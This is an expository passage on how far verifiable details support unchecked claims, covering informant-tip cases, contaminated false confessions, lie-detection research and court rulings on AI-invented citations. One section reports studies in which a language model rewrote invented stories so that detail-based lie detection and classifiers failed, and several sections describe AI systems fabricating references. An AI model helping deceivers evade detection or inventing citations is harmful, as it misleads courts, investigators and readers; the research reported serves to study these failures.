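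The Court upheld the stop but called the case close. Justice White, who still had doubts about *Draper*, wrote the opinion. He gave little weight to the car outside the building, because anyone could have seen it. But the general public could not have known that she would soon leave and drive to that motel. Few people know someone else's itinerary, he reasoned, so a caller who does is likely to know about that person's crimes too.

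Stevens dissented again. He wrote that many people leave home with a briefcase at about the same time every day for a destination their neighbours know, but that the neighbours usually don't know what is in the briefcase. Anyone who knew Vanessa White well enough to hold a grudge against her could have phoned in the same tip.

In *Florida v. J.L.* (2000), an anonymous caller told police in Miami-Dade County that a young Black man in a plaid shirt at a certain bus stop was carrying a gun. Officers found three young Black men there, one of them in a plaid shirt. They saw no gun and nothing threatening, but they frisked him and found a gun in his pocket. The Court held unanimously that the search was unlawful. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote that an accurate description helps police find the person the caller means, but does not show that the caller knows about a hidden crime. The tip had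 to be reliable "in its assertion of illegality", not only in identifying someone.

The shirt and the drive to the motel differ in how often callers with a true accusation get the detail right, divided by how often callers with a false one do. Multiplying the odds that the accusation is true by this ratio gives the odds once the detail is confirmed. If one anonymous accusation in five is true, the odds start at 1 to 4. Nearly everyone who accuses a man at a bus stop can describe his shirt, whether or not he has a gun, so the ratio is about 1 and the chance that the accusation is true stays at about 20%.

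If 60% of callers with a true accusation would know the accused person's travel plans, compared with 10% of those with a false one, the ratio is 6, which raises the chance that the accusation is true from 20% to 60%. If 40% of the false accusers would also know the plans, because they are neighbours with a grudge, the ratio is only 1.5 and the chance rises to about 27%. In *Alabama v. White*, Stevens and the majority disagreed about which of these situations was closer to the truth.

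Extra details add less support than they seem to. Anyone who glances at a man can see his raincoat, slacks, shoes and walking pace, so a caller who gets one of them right will probably get them all right. The many facts Marsh verified in Denver may have shown only that Hereford knew what Draper looked like and when he was coming back.

*Navarette v. California* (2014) tested the limits of the rule in *J.L.* A 911 caller reported that a silver Ford pickup had run her off a highway in northern California, and gave its plate number. Eighteen minutes later, officers found the truck about 19 miles further south, roughly where they would have expected it to be. They followed it for about five minutes and saw nothing wrong with the driving, but stopped it. They smelled marijuana and found 30 pounds of it.

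The Court upheld the stop by five votes to four. Justice Clarence Thomas reasoned that the caller had said, in effect, that she saw the dangerous driving herself. He thought the truck's location suggested she had called soon after the event, with little time to invent a story, and that someone who lies to 911 runs some risk that police will trace the call. Justice Antonin Scalia answered that everyone who saw the truck knew where it was and what it looked like. He also thought five minutes of faultless driving counted against the claim that the driver was drunk.

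Scalia was right that the verified details were almost no evidence of whether the truck ran anyone off the road. The case for the stop depends on the caller's claim to have been there, which is the second thing *Aguilar* required. But police had no way to check that claim, and a caller with a grudge could have made it too.

### Facts only the culprit could know

An informant can also collect inside details of a case without ever speaking to the defendant. In 1988 an inmate of the Los Angeles County jail showed sheriff's deputies how he did this by telephone. Posing as various officials, he gathered enough about a murder case to claim that the defendant, whom he had never met, had confessed to him.

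Confessions raise the same problem, with higher stakes. Prosecutors often tell jurors that a confession must be true because it contains facts that only the culprit could know, such as where the killer left the weapon. That argument is strong only if an innocent suspect would have to guess these facts, since an innocent person would almost never guess several of them correctly.

Brandon Garrett, a law professor then at the University of Virginia, examined that assumption in *The Substance of False Confessions* (2010). Of the first 250 people in the United States whom DNA tests cleared after conviction, 40 had falsely confessed. Garrett studied the records of their interrogations and trials and found that 38 of the 40 confessions included specific, accurate details of the crime. These people had not been there, so someone must have told them the details, probably the police in most cases.

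Garrett calls this contamination. Detectives can give away a fact by putting it in a leading question, by showing the suspect photographs or by taking him to the scene. They can also reject wrong answers until he gives the right one. A detective who is sure of a suspect's guilt may not notice how much he is revealing. Police often recorded only the final statement, so jurors could not hear who had mentioned each fact first. Jurors usually had to rely on detectives, who often testified that the suspect had volunteered the details.

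An error in a confession can reveal where its details came from. Earl Washington, a Virginia farmhand with an intellectual disability, confessed to a 1982 rape and murder and came within days of execution. His confession described the victim as wearing a halter top. She had worn a sundress, but an early police report had mistakenly mentioned a halter top. The murderer would have had no reason to make the same mistake as the police. As with the shared misspelling in Henry Kadia's asylum papers, the inference depends on how rare the error is, and Washington's error is much harder to explain as a coincidence.

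Jeffrey Deskovic was 16 when police in Peekskill, New York, questioned him about the murder of a classmate. According to their testimony, he said he had hit her with a Gatorade bottle, and officers then searched the scene again and found a bottle cap. If this was true, they could not have told him about the bottle, because they did not yet know about it. DNA tests before the trial showed that semen recovered in the case was not his, but the jury convicted him. He spent about sixteen years in prison before a DNA database identified the real killer.

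Garrett's *Contaminated Confessions Revisited* (2015) added 26 false confessions from DNA exonerations in the following five years. All but two contained accurate details of the crime. In nine of these cases, courts convicted people whom DNA tests had already excluded, as in eight of the earlier cases.

Together, the two studies found accurate details in 62 of 66 false confessions, or 94%. If every true confession also contained them, their presence would raise a juror's estimate of guilt from 50% to only about 52%. But the 94% is probably too high for false confessions in general. Garrett studied people who had been convicted, and police or jurors may have dismissed less convincing false confessions earlier. His cases were also mostly rapes and murders, where biological evidence had survived. The studies show that contamination can make a false confession look exactly like a true one, but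 they don't show how often this happens.

The table shows how much depends on that missing figure. It assumes that a juror thinks guilt and innocence equally likely before hearing any details, that 90% of guilty suspects would give accurate details, and that an innocent suspect could not guess them.

| Chance that an innocent suspect picked up the details during questioning | Chance of guilt after the juror hears them |
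|---|---|
| 1% | 99% |
| 10% | 90% |
| 30% | 75% |
| 60% | 60% |
| 90% | 50% |

More correct details add little. Each one makes a lucky guess less likely, but the main danger is that someone told the suspect or informant the details. If a detective has already described the whole scene to a suspect, a confession with eight correct facts is no better evidence than a confession with one.

### Why corroboration rules miss contamination

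American law does not normally allow a conviction based solely on an out-of-court confession. The traditional *corpus delicti* ("body of the crime") rule requires independent evidence that somebody committed the crime, which guards against confessions to crimes that never happened. In 1661, an English court hanged John Perry, his mother and his brother for the murder of William Harrison after Perry had accused himself and both of them. Harrison came home alive the next year.

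In *Opper v. United States* (1954), the Supreme Court adopted a different rule for federal courts. The defendant was a subcontractor who had admitted paying a government employee. The Court held that prosecutors must offer "substantial independent evidence" that tends to show the defendant's statements are trustworthy, but need not prove the whole crime without them. If that evidence supports the essential facts he admitted, jurors may infer that his statements are true. This is close to the reasoning in *Draper*, and it works well when the evidence really is independent, as a bank record of a payment would be.

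Contamination removes that independence. If a detective has read the post-mortem report and let slip what it says, the suspect's confession may repeat it. When a prosecutor then shows the jury that the two match, the match is not independent evidence that the confession is true. The traditional rule does not solve this problem. In a case like Washington's, the victim's body proved beyond doubt that someone had committed a murder, but it could not show whether Washington had.

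Judges could detect much of this if police recorded every interrogation from the first question, as Garrett recommends. They could then see whether the suspect or the detective mentioned the halter top first. Detectives can also keep a few facts from everyone who questions the suspect, so that nobody in the room can reveal them. Either measure would make an accurate detail much stronger evidence by reducing the figure in the table's first column.

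### Two conditions

The informant and confession cases suggest two conditions for counting a correct detail as evidence for an unchecked claim. The detail must be hard to get right without also knowing whether the claim is true, and the source must not have learned it some other way. The plaid shirt in *J.L.* fails the first condition, because anyone at the bus stop could see it. Details from a police file meet the first condition, but they fail the second if a detective has disclosed them to the suspect.

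People who invent stories can exploit the first condition by including true details unrelated to the lie. Experiments on lie detection have examined which details liars choose. The second condition can fail without any intent to deceive, as when an AI system gets a famous paper's title right only because the reference appeared many times in its training data.

Even a detail that meets both conditions may prove less than it seems. Suppose that, on a complete recording, a suspect tells detectives where to find a knife they couldn't find, and it is there. The detectives could not have told him the location, and few innocent people would know it. But he may have heard it from the killer, so the knife shows that he knows something about the murder but not whether he committed it.

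## Lie-detection experiments on verifiable detail

Someone who makes up a story faces what psychologists call the liar's dilemma. He wants to give plenty of detail, because listeners tend to believe detailed accounts, as some of the mock jurors described earlier did, but an investigator might check anything he mentions. He can reduce that risk by giving details that nobody can check. *The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues*, a review, contrasts a suspect who says she was alone in her kitchen during a burglary with one who says she was on the number 25 bus, where investigators could check her story with the driver, other passengers and perhaps a camera.

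In 2014 the psychologists Galit Nahari, Aldert Vrij and Ronald Fisher turned this dilemma into a test called the verifiability approach. They predicted that truth tellers would give more verifiable details than liars, so coders count those details in a statement. The review *Verbal Lie Detection* lists four kinds: activities with a named person, activities that a named person saw, activities that a camera recorded, and activities that left a trace, such as a phone call or a receipt. If the prediction is right, a checkable detail is some evidence for the rest of a statement even before anyone checks it.

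### Denying the theft of an exam

In a typical experiment, Verschuere, Schutte and colleagues repeated one of the 2014 experiments at the University of Amsterdam (*The verifiability approach to deception detection*, 2021). They registered their hypotheses and analysis before collecting data, so they could not pick whichever analysis looked best afterwards. Independent tests were scarce. An earlier review had found 13 published reports, each co-authored by at least one of the approach's three originators.

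The experimenter sent 34 of the 72 participants to steal a statistics exam from a department's mailbox and copy it. The other 38 spent fifteen minutes on their ordinary business around campus. When they returned, the experimenter told all of them that someone had stolen an exam and that they were suspects. The thieves had to deny it and claim that they too had been going about their ordinary business.

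The information protocol came next, a warning that the interviewer will look at whether the details in a statement can be verified, with an explanation of what makes a detail verifiable. It should help honest people more than liars, because an honest person can try to recall a witness or a receipt. Participants had ten minutes to prepare, then wrote their statement by hand for an interviewer who did not know who was lying. They expected anyone the interviewer believed to enter a draw for €35, and anyone else to have to write a second statement.

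Two coders, who also did not know who had lied, counted everything that participants said they had seen, heard, felt or done, with its place and time. They marked each detail as verifiable or unverifiable. In a pilot statement, a student described ordering a tempeh sandwich and hearing that it would take five minutes. The coders treated the person at the counter as a witness, because the place and time were enough to identify that person. The student's remark that he had felt a bit overwhelmed did not count as a detail.

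| Average number of details | Truth tellers | Liars | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiable | 7.2 | 3.8 | 0.50 |
| Unverifiable | 17.6 | 13.8 | 0.38 |
| All details | 24.8 | 17.6 | 0.80 |

The effect size d is the gap between the two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely people within a group differ. The main prediction held, since truth tellers gave nearly twice as many verifiable details as liars. But the effect size was less than half the 1.14 found in the 2014 experiment. Truth tellers in that experiment had thirty minutes on campus instead of fifteen, so they may have had more to report. Effects also commonly shrink by about half when other researchers repeat an experiment.

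The other two rows do not fit the theory well. *Digging Further Into the Speech of Liars*, an article on the approach, describes liars as inflating their accounts with false details that nobody can check. In Amsterdam the truth tellers also gave more uncheckable details, though the difference could be chance. Counting every detail separated the groups better than counting only the verifiable ones, and did so in the 2014 data as well (1.56 against 1.14). Verschuere and colleagues argue that researchers should prefer the simpler count unless sorting the details adds something, which seems right.

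The experiment may have been a weak test of the mechanism, though, because the mechanism depends on liars fearing that their details will be checked, and only 46% of the participants thought the interviewer was likely to do so. Among those 33 people, the effect for verifiable details was 0.64, but with so few people the true value could be anywhere from about zero to well over 1.

### Two summaries of one small literature

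Two teams published meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments, in March 2021. Palena, Caso and colleagues (2021), including Vrij and Nahari, combined 20 comparisons of liars with truth tellers in *The Verifiability Approach*, covering 1,532 people. They found an effect of g = 0.42, where g is a version of d corrected for small samples. *Verbal Lie Detection* counts 14 studies behind that figure, so some studies must have supplied more than one comparison. Verschuere, Bogaard and Meijer (2021), in *Discriminating deceptive from truthful statements using the verifiability approach*, combined 28 comparisons and found d = 0.49, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.25 to 0.74.

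So few reports have been published that the two teams must have drawn largely on the same experiments, which makes their agreement less reassuring. The experiments were also small, averaging about 77 people per comparison in Palena's analysis, and their results varied widely. The effect was 1.22 in one study of insurance claims, 0.28 in one at an airport and −0.03 in one of faked post-traumatic stress.

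The effect was substantially larger when the statement was a suspect's alibi, which makes sense because a thief cannot have a café receipt for the minutes he spent at the mailbox. It was smaller when speakers had an incentive to appear credible. A real suspect usually offers an alibi and has a very strong incentive, so the experiments don't show whether the effect would be larger or smaller in a police station. Palena and colleagues also found that the information protocol changed the size of the effect, and *Verbal Lie Detection* reports that it makes the effect stronger.

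Both teams found that verifiable details made up a larger share of truth tellers' accounts than of liars', with an effect of 0.49 in each analysis. This is the best evidence that liars avoid checkable details, because the share does not rise just because someone talks more. But in the Amsterdam replication, the effect on the share was only 0.23 and could have been chance. Neither team found good evidence that liars give more unverifiable details than truth tellers, so liars seem to leave out checkable details more than they add uncheckable ones.

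### What an effect of 0.49 is worth

Suppose an interviewer hears equal numbers of liars and truth tellers, and the number of verifiable details in each group follows a bell curve with the same spread. The two averages are 0.49 standard deviations apart. The best single cut-off lies halfway between them, 0.245 standard deviations from each. The share of each group on the correct side is

Φ(d/2) = Φ(0.245) ≈ 59.7%,

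where Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a given point. Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026), in *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, use the same formula and report the same figure. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so the count adds about ten correct answers in every hundred.

About 60 of 100 truth tellers score above the cut-off, and so do about 40 of 100 liars. The likelihood ratio is 60/40, or about 1.5, the same kind of ratio used to measure what an informant's correct details were worth. A score above the cut-off raises a 50% chance that a speaker is honest to 60%, and a 20% chance to about 27%. The confidence interval around 0.49 corresponds to an accuracy of 55% to 64%.

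An extreme count is stronger evidence. For bell curves with equal spread, the likelihood ratio of a count is e^(d·x), where x is its distance in standard deviations from the midpoint between the two groups' averages. A statement two standard deviations above the truth tellers' average has x = 2.245 and a ratio of about 3, which raises a 50% probability that the statement is true to 75%. But only about one truth teller in forty-four would produce a statement that detailed.

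These figures are closer to a best case than to what a detective would achieve. Real counts do not follow a bell curve. In the exam experiment, the standard deviation was larger than the average in both groups, because many people gave almost no verifiable details and a few gave a great many. The cut-off is also a problem. Vrij, Palena and colleagues (2021), in *The Relationship between Complications, Common Knowledge Details and Self-handicapping Strategies and Veracity*, report practitioners' complaints that they cannot count details during an interview and do not know how many an honest person should give, since some people talk more than others and some events leave more to describe.

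Combining many cues helps somewhat. Loconte's team pooled 3,653 computer models that classify statements as true or false and found an average accuracy of 74.4%. Trained people who score statements by hand on a list of cues reach about 70%. If one eyewitness in twenty is lying, the figure used earlier, then a witness labeled a liar by a tool with 74.4% accuracy has only about a 13% chance of lying. Even 74.4% may be too high, because only 12% of the reports used statements whose truth the researchers could fully verify.

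### Judging by detail alone

If the total amount of detail is the better cue, an interviewer may not need to count anything. Verschuere, Lin and colleagues tested this in the nine studies of *The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection* (2023). Some participants judged whether statements were true, using any clue they liked. Others rated only how detailed or only how verifiable each statement was, and the researchers treated the high-rated statements as true.

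In the second and third studies, ratings of detail classified 65–67% of the statements correctly and ratings of verifiability 69–70%. Direct judgments of truth were correct 50–52% of the time, no better than chance. With only 64 statements, the gap between detail and verifiability is three statements at most. All 64 came from the stolen-exam experiment, in which the researchers already knew that truth tellers had given more detail. A fourth study, using interview transcripts in German, also found that ratings of detail were more accurate than direct judgments.

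These percentages also come from averaging the ratings of roughly ten to sixteen people in the detail group for each statement, which cancels out much of the individual error. In the last two studies people made their own decision on each statement, and those who judged by detail alone were right 59% and 66% of the time. Four interviewers did much better face to face, using the rule that anyone who scored at least six out of ten for detail was telling the truth. They judged 79% of the people they interviewed correctly and caught 67% of the liars. But there were only 44 interviews, so the margin of error on the 79% is about twelve percentage points either way.

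The studies' boldest claim was that people detect lies better with one good cue than with several. Zickfeld and Elbæk (2025), in *A comment on "The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection"*, replicated that result for the ninth study but not for the eighth. They found an accuracy of 62.4% with detail alone and 64.2% with four cues. Both are better than guessing, so detail is still a modestly useful cue, and the disagreement is about whether people should ignore the others.

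The link between detail and truthfulness is probably more modest than the exam statements suggest. In the meta-analysis by Vrij and colleagues, the effect was 0.28 to 0.45 for total detail and 0.51 to 0.62 for complications. Complications are small events that make a story less simple, such as a friend who turns out to be waiting at a different entrance. The same team introduced this cue, so it needs independent testing, which shrank the effect of verifiable details.

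The 2023 researchers name two main limits. They instructed people to lie, and liars with more at stake may work harder to add detail to their stories. The cue also applies only when honest speakers are willing and able to describe an event in detail, so a truthful asylum seeker who avoids talking about torture would look like a liar by this test.

### Lies inside true accounts

Most of these experiments compare a true story with an invented one, but a liar can often take a true story and change only part of it. Loconte and Kleinberg (2025), in *When lies are mostly truthful*, asked 1,042 people to write a true account of something that had happened to them, and a version with lies that would gain them something, such as a bigger insurance payment. Participants also marked the lies. One participant described a driver who ignored a stop sign and hit the participant's car. The false version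 kept the crash and added an injury to the participant's mother.

On average the lies made up about a third of the words, and participants based more than a third of the lies directly on their own past experiences. The best computer model told the two versions apart 64% of the time. The false versions were slightly longer, at 145 words against 132, the opposite of what the detail cue predicts. Automatic counts of names, times, places and quantities, a rough measure of verifiable detail, did not differ significantly overall. The researchers warn that their instructions may have encouraged people to add material, but anyone who exaggerates an insurance claim has the same reason to do so.

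For accounts like these, checking a few details at random is much better than counting them. Suppose honest accounts get 95% of their details right and lying ones 68%, errors are independent, and an investigator starts with a 50% chance that the account is honest. One confirmed detail raises that chance to 58%, and five raise it to about 84%. If the first check fails, the chance drops from 50% to 14%.

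Liars choose what to lie about, though. If the participant with the injured mother keeps everything about the crash accurate, an investigator can confirm the road, the stop sign and the other driver without learning anything about her leg. Those details would be equally accurate in a true account and a false one, so confirming them has a likelihood ratio of 1, as it did for the plaid shirt in *Florida v. J.L.* An investigator would learn much more from one hospital record than from the whole crash report.

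### Stories rewritten with AI

AI systems make it easy to add detail. *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks* (Kleinberg, Loconte and Verschuere, 2025) used 243 true stories and 262 invented ones about events in people's lives. When readers rated only the amount of detail, the true stories scored higher, but the effect was just 0.30, which would sort about 56% of the stories correctly. A language model then rewrote the invented stories to appeal to readers who look for detail. The effect dropped to −0.04, so the amount of detail no longer distinguished true stories from invented ones.

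The 2025 figure of 0.30 is far below the 0.97 that the 2023 paper reported in one of its studies. Part of the gap arises because the 2023 figure measures how consistently each judge rated a batch of true statements above a batch of false ones, while the 2025 figure compares individual stories. The material also differed, since the 2025 stories were everyday memories, and the people who invented theirs worked from a summary of a real event.

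The rewriting worked only against the test it targeted. When the model rewrote stories to fool a computer classifier instead, detail still helped readers detect lies a little, with an effect of 0.36. So a reader who uses an unexpected cue may keep some advantage, at least until liars learn the cue.

*Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues, 2026) compared people with a language model, Llama 3.3, at this task. Each got one statement and up to ten attempts to make a classifier change its verdict without changing the statement's meaning. The model made 91% of the false statements pass as true, compared with 53% for people, but it made only 4% of the true statements look false, compared with 52% for people. Pfründer and colleagues suggest that the model makes changes that the classifier associates with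 truth, whatever the statement is about.

Both experiments changed how a story reads but not the events it describes. That is enough to fool a test based on how the story reads, though not an investigator who would phone the hospital to check it.

### Checkable and checked

The verifiability experiments measure almost entirely whether a detail could be checked, which is easy to confuse with whether someone checked it and it held up. The Amsterdam coders marked the sandwich order as verifiable without asking anyone at the cafeteria about it, and the warning to participants was about whether their details *could* be verified.

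An example with invented numbers shows how much the signals can differ. Suppose that half of all speakers are honest, and that 60% of truth tellers and 40% of liars mention paying by card at the relevant time, so the mention has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. The bank confirms 95% of the truth tellers' payments. It also confirms 30% of the liars' payments, perhaps because a friend had used the card.

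| What the interviewer learns | Truth tellers | Liars | Chance that the speaker is honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| The speaker mentions a payment, and nobody checks | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| The speaker mentions a payment, and the bank confirms it | 57% | 12% | 83% |
| The speaker mentions a payment, and the bank has no record of it | 3% | 28% | 10% |
| The speaker mentions no payment | 40% | 60% | 40% |

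Mentioning the payment raises the estimated probability that the speaker is telling the truth by ten percentage points. If the bank then confirms the payment, the estimate rises by another 23 points, and if the bank denies it, the estimate falls by 50. An interviewer who is impressed by a checkable detail but doesn't check it has only the weaker part of the evidence.

Liars hold back checkable details because somebody might check them. If police or insurers began to accept such details without checking, liars would have no reason to leave them out, and the figure in the first row would drift back towards 50%. Besides catching some lies, occasional checks therefore keep the unchecked details informative.

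### Sources that do not hold back

The verifiability approach depends on a speaker who knows that a detail is false and leaves it out to avoid exposure. An honest witness who misremembers the number of a bus will still give it, because he believes it. Being checkable does not make his details more reliable, so the approach can at best detect lies, not mistakes.

People who invent things usually avoid details that can be checked, but a language model citing from memory does not. A fabricated citation gives authors, a journal, a year and page numbers, which is more verifiable detail than almost any statement by a suspect contains. If a system attaches equally precise references to its true and false claims, the presence of a reference has a likelihood ratio of 1. Readers used to human liars may still find the precision reassuring.

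Training could make a model cautious in a way similar to liars. If developers penalised citations that fail a check, the model might produce fewer references where it has no good source. An unchecked citation would then be weak evidence for its claim, as a checkable alibi is weak evidence for a suspect's story. But the effect would be limited to the errors that developers check for. If they checked only that each paper exists, training would do little to discourage citations of real papers that don't support the claim. These experiments studied human speakers and writers, so they don't show whether any AI system behaves this way.

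A person who puts an AI answer into a document under their own name does have reason to fear a check. That fear can lead them to remove a citation they know is bad, but if they have not looked the citations up, they will not know which ones to remove.

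## Court declarations and conference papers with invented citations

Courts and scientific conferences have received signed documents containing citations that an AI system invented, and have had to decide what to do with the rest of each document. Their responses range from removing one paragraph to banning the authors for a year. In most of these cases nobody claims that the author knew the citation was false, so the maxim would not apply, because courts limit it to willful falsehoods.

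### A misinformation expert's declaration

Minnesota law restricts spreading deepfakes (realistic fake recordings or images) to injure a political candidate or influence an election. Christopher Kohls and Mary Franson challenged the law on free-speech grounds and asked a federal court to block it while the case continued. The state's attorney general, Keith Ellison, defended it with sworn declarations from two professors, Jevin West of the University of Washington and Jeff Hancock of Stanford. Both gave general background on AI and the dangers of deepfakes.

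The plaintiffs alleged that Hancock had cited fabricated material. He then admitted that two of the articles he cited did not exist and that he had named the wrong authors for a third. He had used OpenAI's GPT-4o to help draft the declaration and had not verified the references it gave. He stood by all his claims, including those that cited the invented articles. Ellison asked to file a corrected declaration.

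In *Kohls v. Ellison*, decided on 10 January 2025, Judge Laura Provinzino of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota found Hancock's explanation plausible and did not believe he had cited fake sources on purpose. She did not dispute that he was qualified, and she accepted that his claims might be accurate. She still excluded the whole declaration, because the fake citations had shattered "his credibility with this Court".

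### Reliability, the oath and harm

Provinzino's order gives several reasons, which support different responses. One is that expert testimony has to be reliable. Hancock normally uses software to check the references in his academic articles, but he skipped that step here, so his good record as a scholar was a poor guide to this document. The invented articles count against every other citation in the declaration and against any sentence he took from GPT-4o without much thought. They count much less against what he already knew about deepfakes, but a judge reading the declaration could not tell which sentences came from GPT-4o and which from his own knowledge.

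She also relied on the oath. Hancock had signed under penalty of perjury, which is supposed to make people careful, and she wrote that courts should be able to trust such declarations. This resembles the old English view that a witness who breaks the oath loses the right to be believed. But perjury requires a willful lie, and she had accepted that Hancock didn't tell one. His error shows only that the oath failed to make him careful this time. The same carelessness made the declaration unreliable, so it should not count against him twice.

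She was also concerned that fake sources waste the opposing side's time and money, use up the court's time and damage the legal system's reputation. Judges had already punished lawyers for citing them, and she thought experts should face the same consequences. Her argument about harm would be just as strong if every claim in the declaration were true.

A judge can respond to a bad citation by discounting the document, which means believing its other statements less because of the error, or by penalising it so that its author and others will check next time. The size of the discount depends on how well the error predicts other errors, while the decision to penalise depends on how much carelessness the penalty prevents and what harm it does.

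The order looks more like a penalty than its language about credibility suggests. If reliability had been the only problem, the judge could have accepted a corrected declaration with real articles, checked the support for each claim and weighed it accordingly. The missed filing deadline might have justified refusing the new version, but she did not rely on it. She declined to consider Hancock's testimony at all and treated the request to correct it as moot.

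Excluding Hancock's declaration also deprived the judge of little information, because she admitted West's declaration, which covered similar ground. If Hancock had been the only expert on some disputed fact, she would have known less when she decided whether to block the law.

The plaintiffs also misused a source. They argued that West's 2020 book had rejected the regulation of misinformation, but they quoted only part of a paragraph and left out a later passage saying that regulation of social media could be justified. Provinzino noticed the selective quotation and rejected the argument that depended on it, but she still granted another part of the same motion. She treated the two invented articles more severely, excluding the whole declaration that cited them.

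Some of that difference is justified, because lawyers argue for a side and a judge can open the book they quote, whereas an expert asks the judge to believe things she cannot easily check. But a selective quotation is more likely to be deliberate than Hancock's mistake, and under the traditional maxim, willfulness would have mattered more than the kind of error.

### The wrong title in *Concord*

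In *Concord Music Group v. Anthropic*, a federal judge in California faced a smaller error. Music publishers had sued Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, over its use of copyrighted material in training. The sides disagreed about how many records of Claude's prompts and outputs Anthropic should hand over. Olivia Chen, an Anthropic data scientist, submitted a declaration proposing a sample with a relative margin of error of 25%, so if lyrics appeared in 4 of every 10,000 records, the estimate should fall between 3 and 5.

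One of her footnotes cited an article whose title and authors did not match any real paper. Dukanovic (2025) gave the explanation from Anthropic's lawyers in *Declaration of Ivana Dukanovic Related to ECF No. 365*. A colleague had found a real article through a Google search, and Dukanovic had asked Claude to format a citation from the link. Claude returned the right journal, year and link but the wrong title and authors. Dukanovic's team then opened the article and corrected the volume and page numbers, but overlooked the title and authors. They also missed a wrong title in another footnote and an extra word in a company's name.

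This was a corrupted citation, since the link and page numbers still led to the real article. The correct volume and pages don't show that Claude was mostly accurate, because the lawyers had corrected them. The corrections make the oversight harder to understand, since whoever fixed the page numbers had the article open. Bloomberg Law's *Judge Partly Strikes Anthropic Expert’s Report, Citing AI Error* (2025) quotes Judge Susan van Keulen as also finding it unclear how the error "could have escaped correction" during a manual check.

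The publishers cited *Kohls* and asked Magistrate Judge van Keulen to exclude the whole declaration. On 23 May 2025 she struck only the paragraph that relied on the citation. According to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge van Keulen strikes part of Anthropic’s Olivia Chen’s declaration*, she also found that the error undermined the declaration's credibility, and took this into account in her ruling. She ordered 5 million records, after the publishers had wanted 25 million and Anthropic had offered 1 million.

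If Dukanovic's account is right, Claude introduced the error while formatting a footnote, after Chen had already formed her opinion. The other two errors were of the same kind. The three errors are good evidence that nobody had properly checked the wording of the footnotes, but weak evidence against Chen's statistics.

The publishers answered that this account came from a lawyer describing what Chen had done. Chen herself had not explained how she prepared the declaration or whether she had used Claude. The publishers had asked to question her, but Fortune (2025) reports that van Keulen refused. Some loss of credibility for the whole declaration seems fair while the cause was uncertain, though Chen's answers might have settled it either way.

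At the hearing, van Keulen had said there was a "world of difference" between a missed citation and an AI hallucination. The distinction matters because a person who miscopies a title has usually looked at it, while a language model can produce a title without consulting the article. A hallucination therefore gives readers reason to ask what else the model wrote. In *Concord*, as far as anyone showed, it wrote only a few footnotes, whereas Hancock had used a model to draft his text.

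A wrong author name may reveal little even about the rest of the same reference. In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) had nine openly available models cite papers from memory and found that author names were wrong far more often than titles or years. They then trained simple classifiers on one model's internal activity to detect errors in each part of a reference. A classifier trained on one part performed close to chance on the others. This suggests that the errors arise somewhat separately inside the model, but it doesn't measure how often they occur together. Claude was also working from a link, whereas these models cited from memory.

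### What the real article supported

In Concord Music Group's *Publishers’ Response to Declaration of Ivana Dukanovic Related to ECF No. 365* (2025), the publishers disputed that the article Chen had meant to cite supported her proposed 25% margin of error. This was their best point, because the article recommends a margin between 10% and 50% for rare events, while Anthropic had told the court that 25% was "widely accepted for extremely rare events". Dukanovic called the article "entirely consistent" with Chen's figure, which is true, but it is equally consistent with 12% or 45%.

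Dukanovic also wrote that Chen had based the 25% on her own expertise, with the article as additional support. On that reading, the citation adequately supported Chen's claim that 25% is reasonable but not Anthropic's claim that it is widely accepted, even after the lawyers had supplied the correct title.

The choice of margin matters a great deal because the sample needed grows with the inverse square of the margin. If Anthropic's 1 million records corresponded to a margin of 25%, a margin of 50% would need only 250,000 records, and one of 10% would need 6.25 million. The judge's 5 million would then give a margin of about 11%, inside the article's range, and the publishers' 25 million would give 5%, outside it.

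The invented title got most of the attention. Correcting it would not have changed the sample size, but checking whether the real article justified 25% could have changed it severalfold. A bad citation can prompt people to read the source, and here reading it was more useful than anything the error revealed about Chen.

### Experts who used AI with no bad citation

Courts have also ruled on experts who used chatbots but cited no invented sources. *Expert Testimony in the Age of Generative AI*, an article by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes two examples. In *Matter of Weber*, a 2024 New York case about a family trust, an expert used a chatbot to double-check his calculations. He could not remember his prompts or explain the chatbot's sources, and the judge rejected his valuation as unreliable and speculative. In *Ferlito v. Harbor Freight Tools*, from April 2025, an expert wrote his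 report from decades of experience and then used a chatbot to confirm his conclusions. The judge refused to exclude his testimony.

The two experts used AI for much the same purpose, but Ferlito's expert could show where his opinion came from. The expert in *Weber* had trouble explaining his method and had also left out fund fees and taxes. These judges asked directly how much the opinion depended on AI, which a reader can't tell from a bad citation. Provinzino suggested that lawyers may now have to ask their witnesses the same thing before filing a declaration.

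### Bad references in accepted papers

NeurIPS, one of the largest AI research conferences, sends each submitted paper to at least three reviewers and accepts about a quarter. In January 2026 GPTZero, which sells tools for detecting AI-written text and invented references, published an audit of the papers accepted for the 2025 conference. *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers* (Shmatko, Adam and colleagues) reports at least 100 confirmed invented citations in 4,841 papers. The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference* counts 51 affected papers, and *NeurIPS, one of the world's top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers* (Goldman, 2026) counts at least 53.

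GPTZero has a commercial interest in finding problems, but a staff member checked every flagged reference by hand, and others can verify whether a paper exists. The company's definition is broad, covering both pure inventions, with authors such as "John Smith" and "Jane Doe", and real papers cited with a paraphrased title or extra authors. These corrupted citations of real papers sometimes still lead to the right paper.

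The errors were clustered. The 100 bad references appeared in 51 papers, but if they had fallen at random among all 4,841 papers, they would have landed in about 99. Suppose each paper had forty references. Then about one reference in 1,900 was bad overall, but in a paper with one known bad reference, the chance that any other reference was also bad was at least 2.5%, nearly fifty times higher. That chance would be higher still if a few papers contained most of the bad references. One bad reference is therefore a serious warning about the rest of the list, though nearly all of the list may still be real.

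This calculation covers references, not results. GPTZero's chief executive, Edward Tian, told Goldman that about half of the affected papers were probably AI-generated or had used AI heavily. If so, the same carelessness may have affected the experiments. But tools that detect AI-written text make mistakes, and Tian gave no comparable figure for papers without invented citations.

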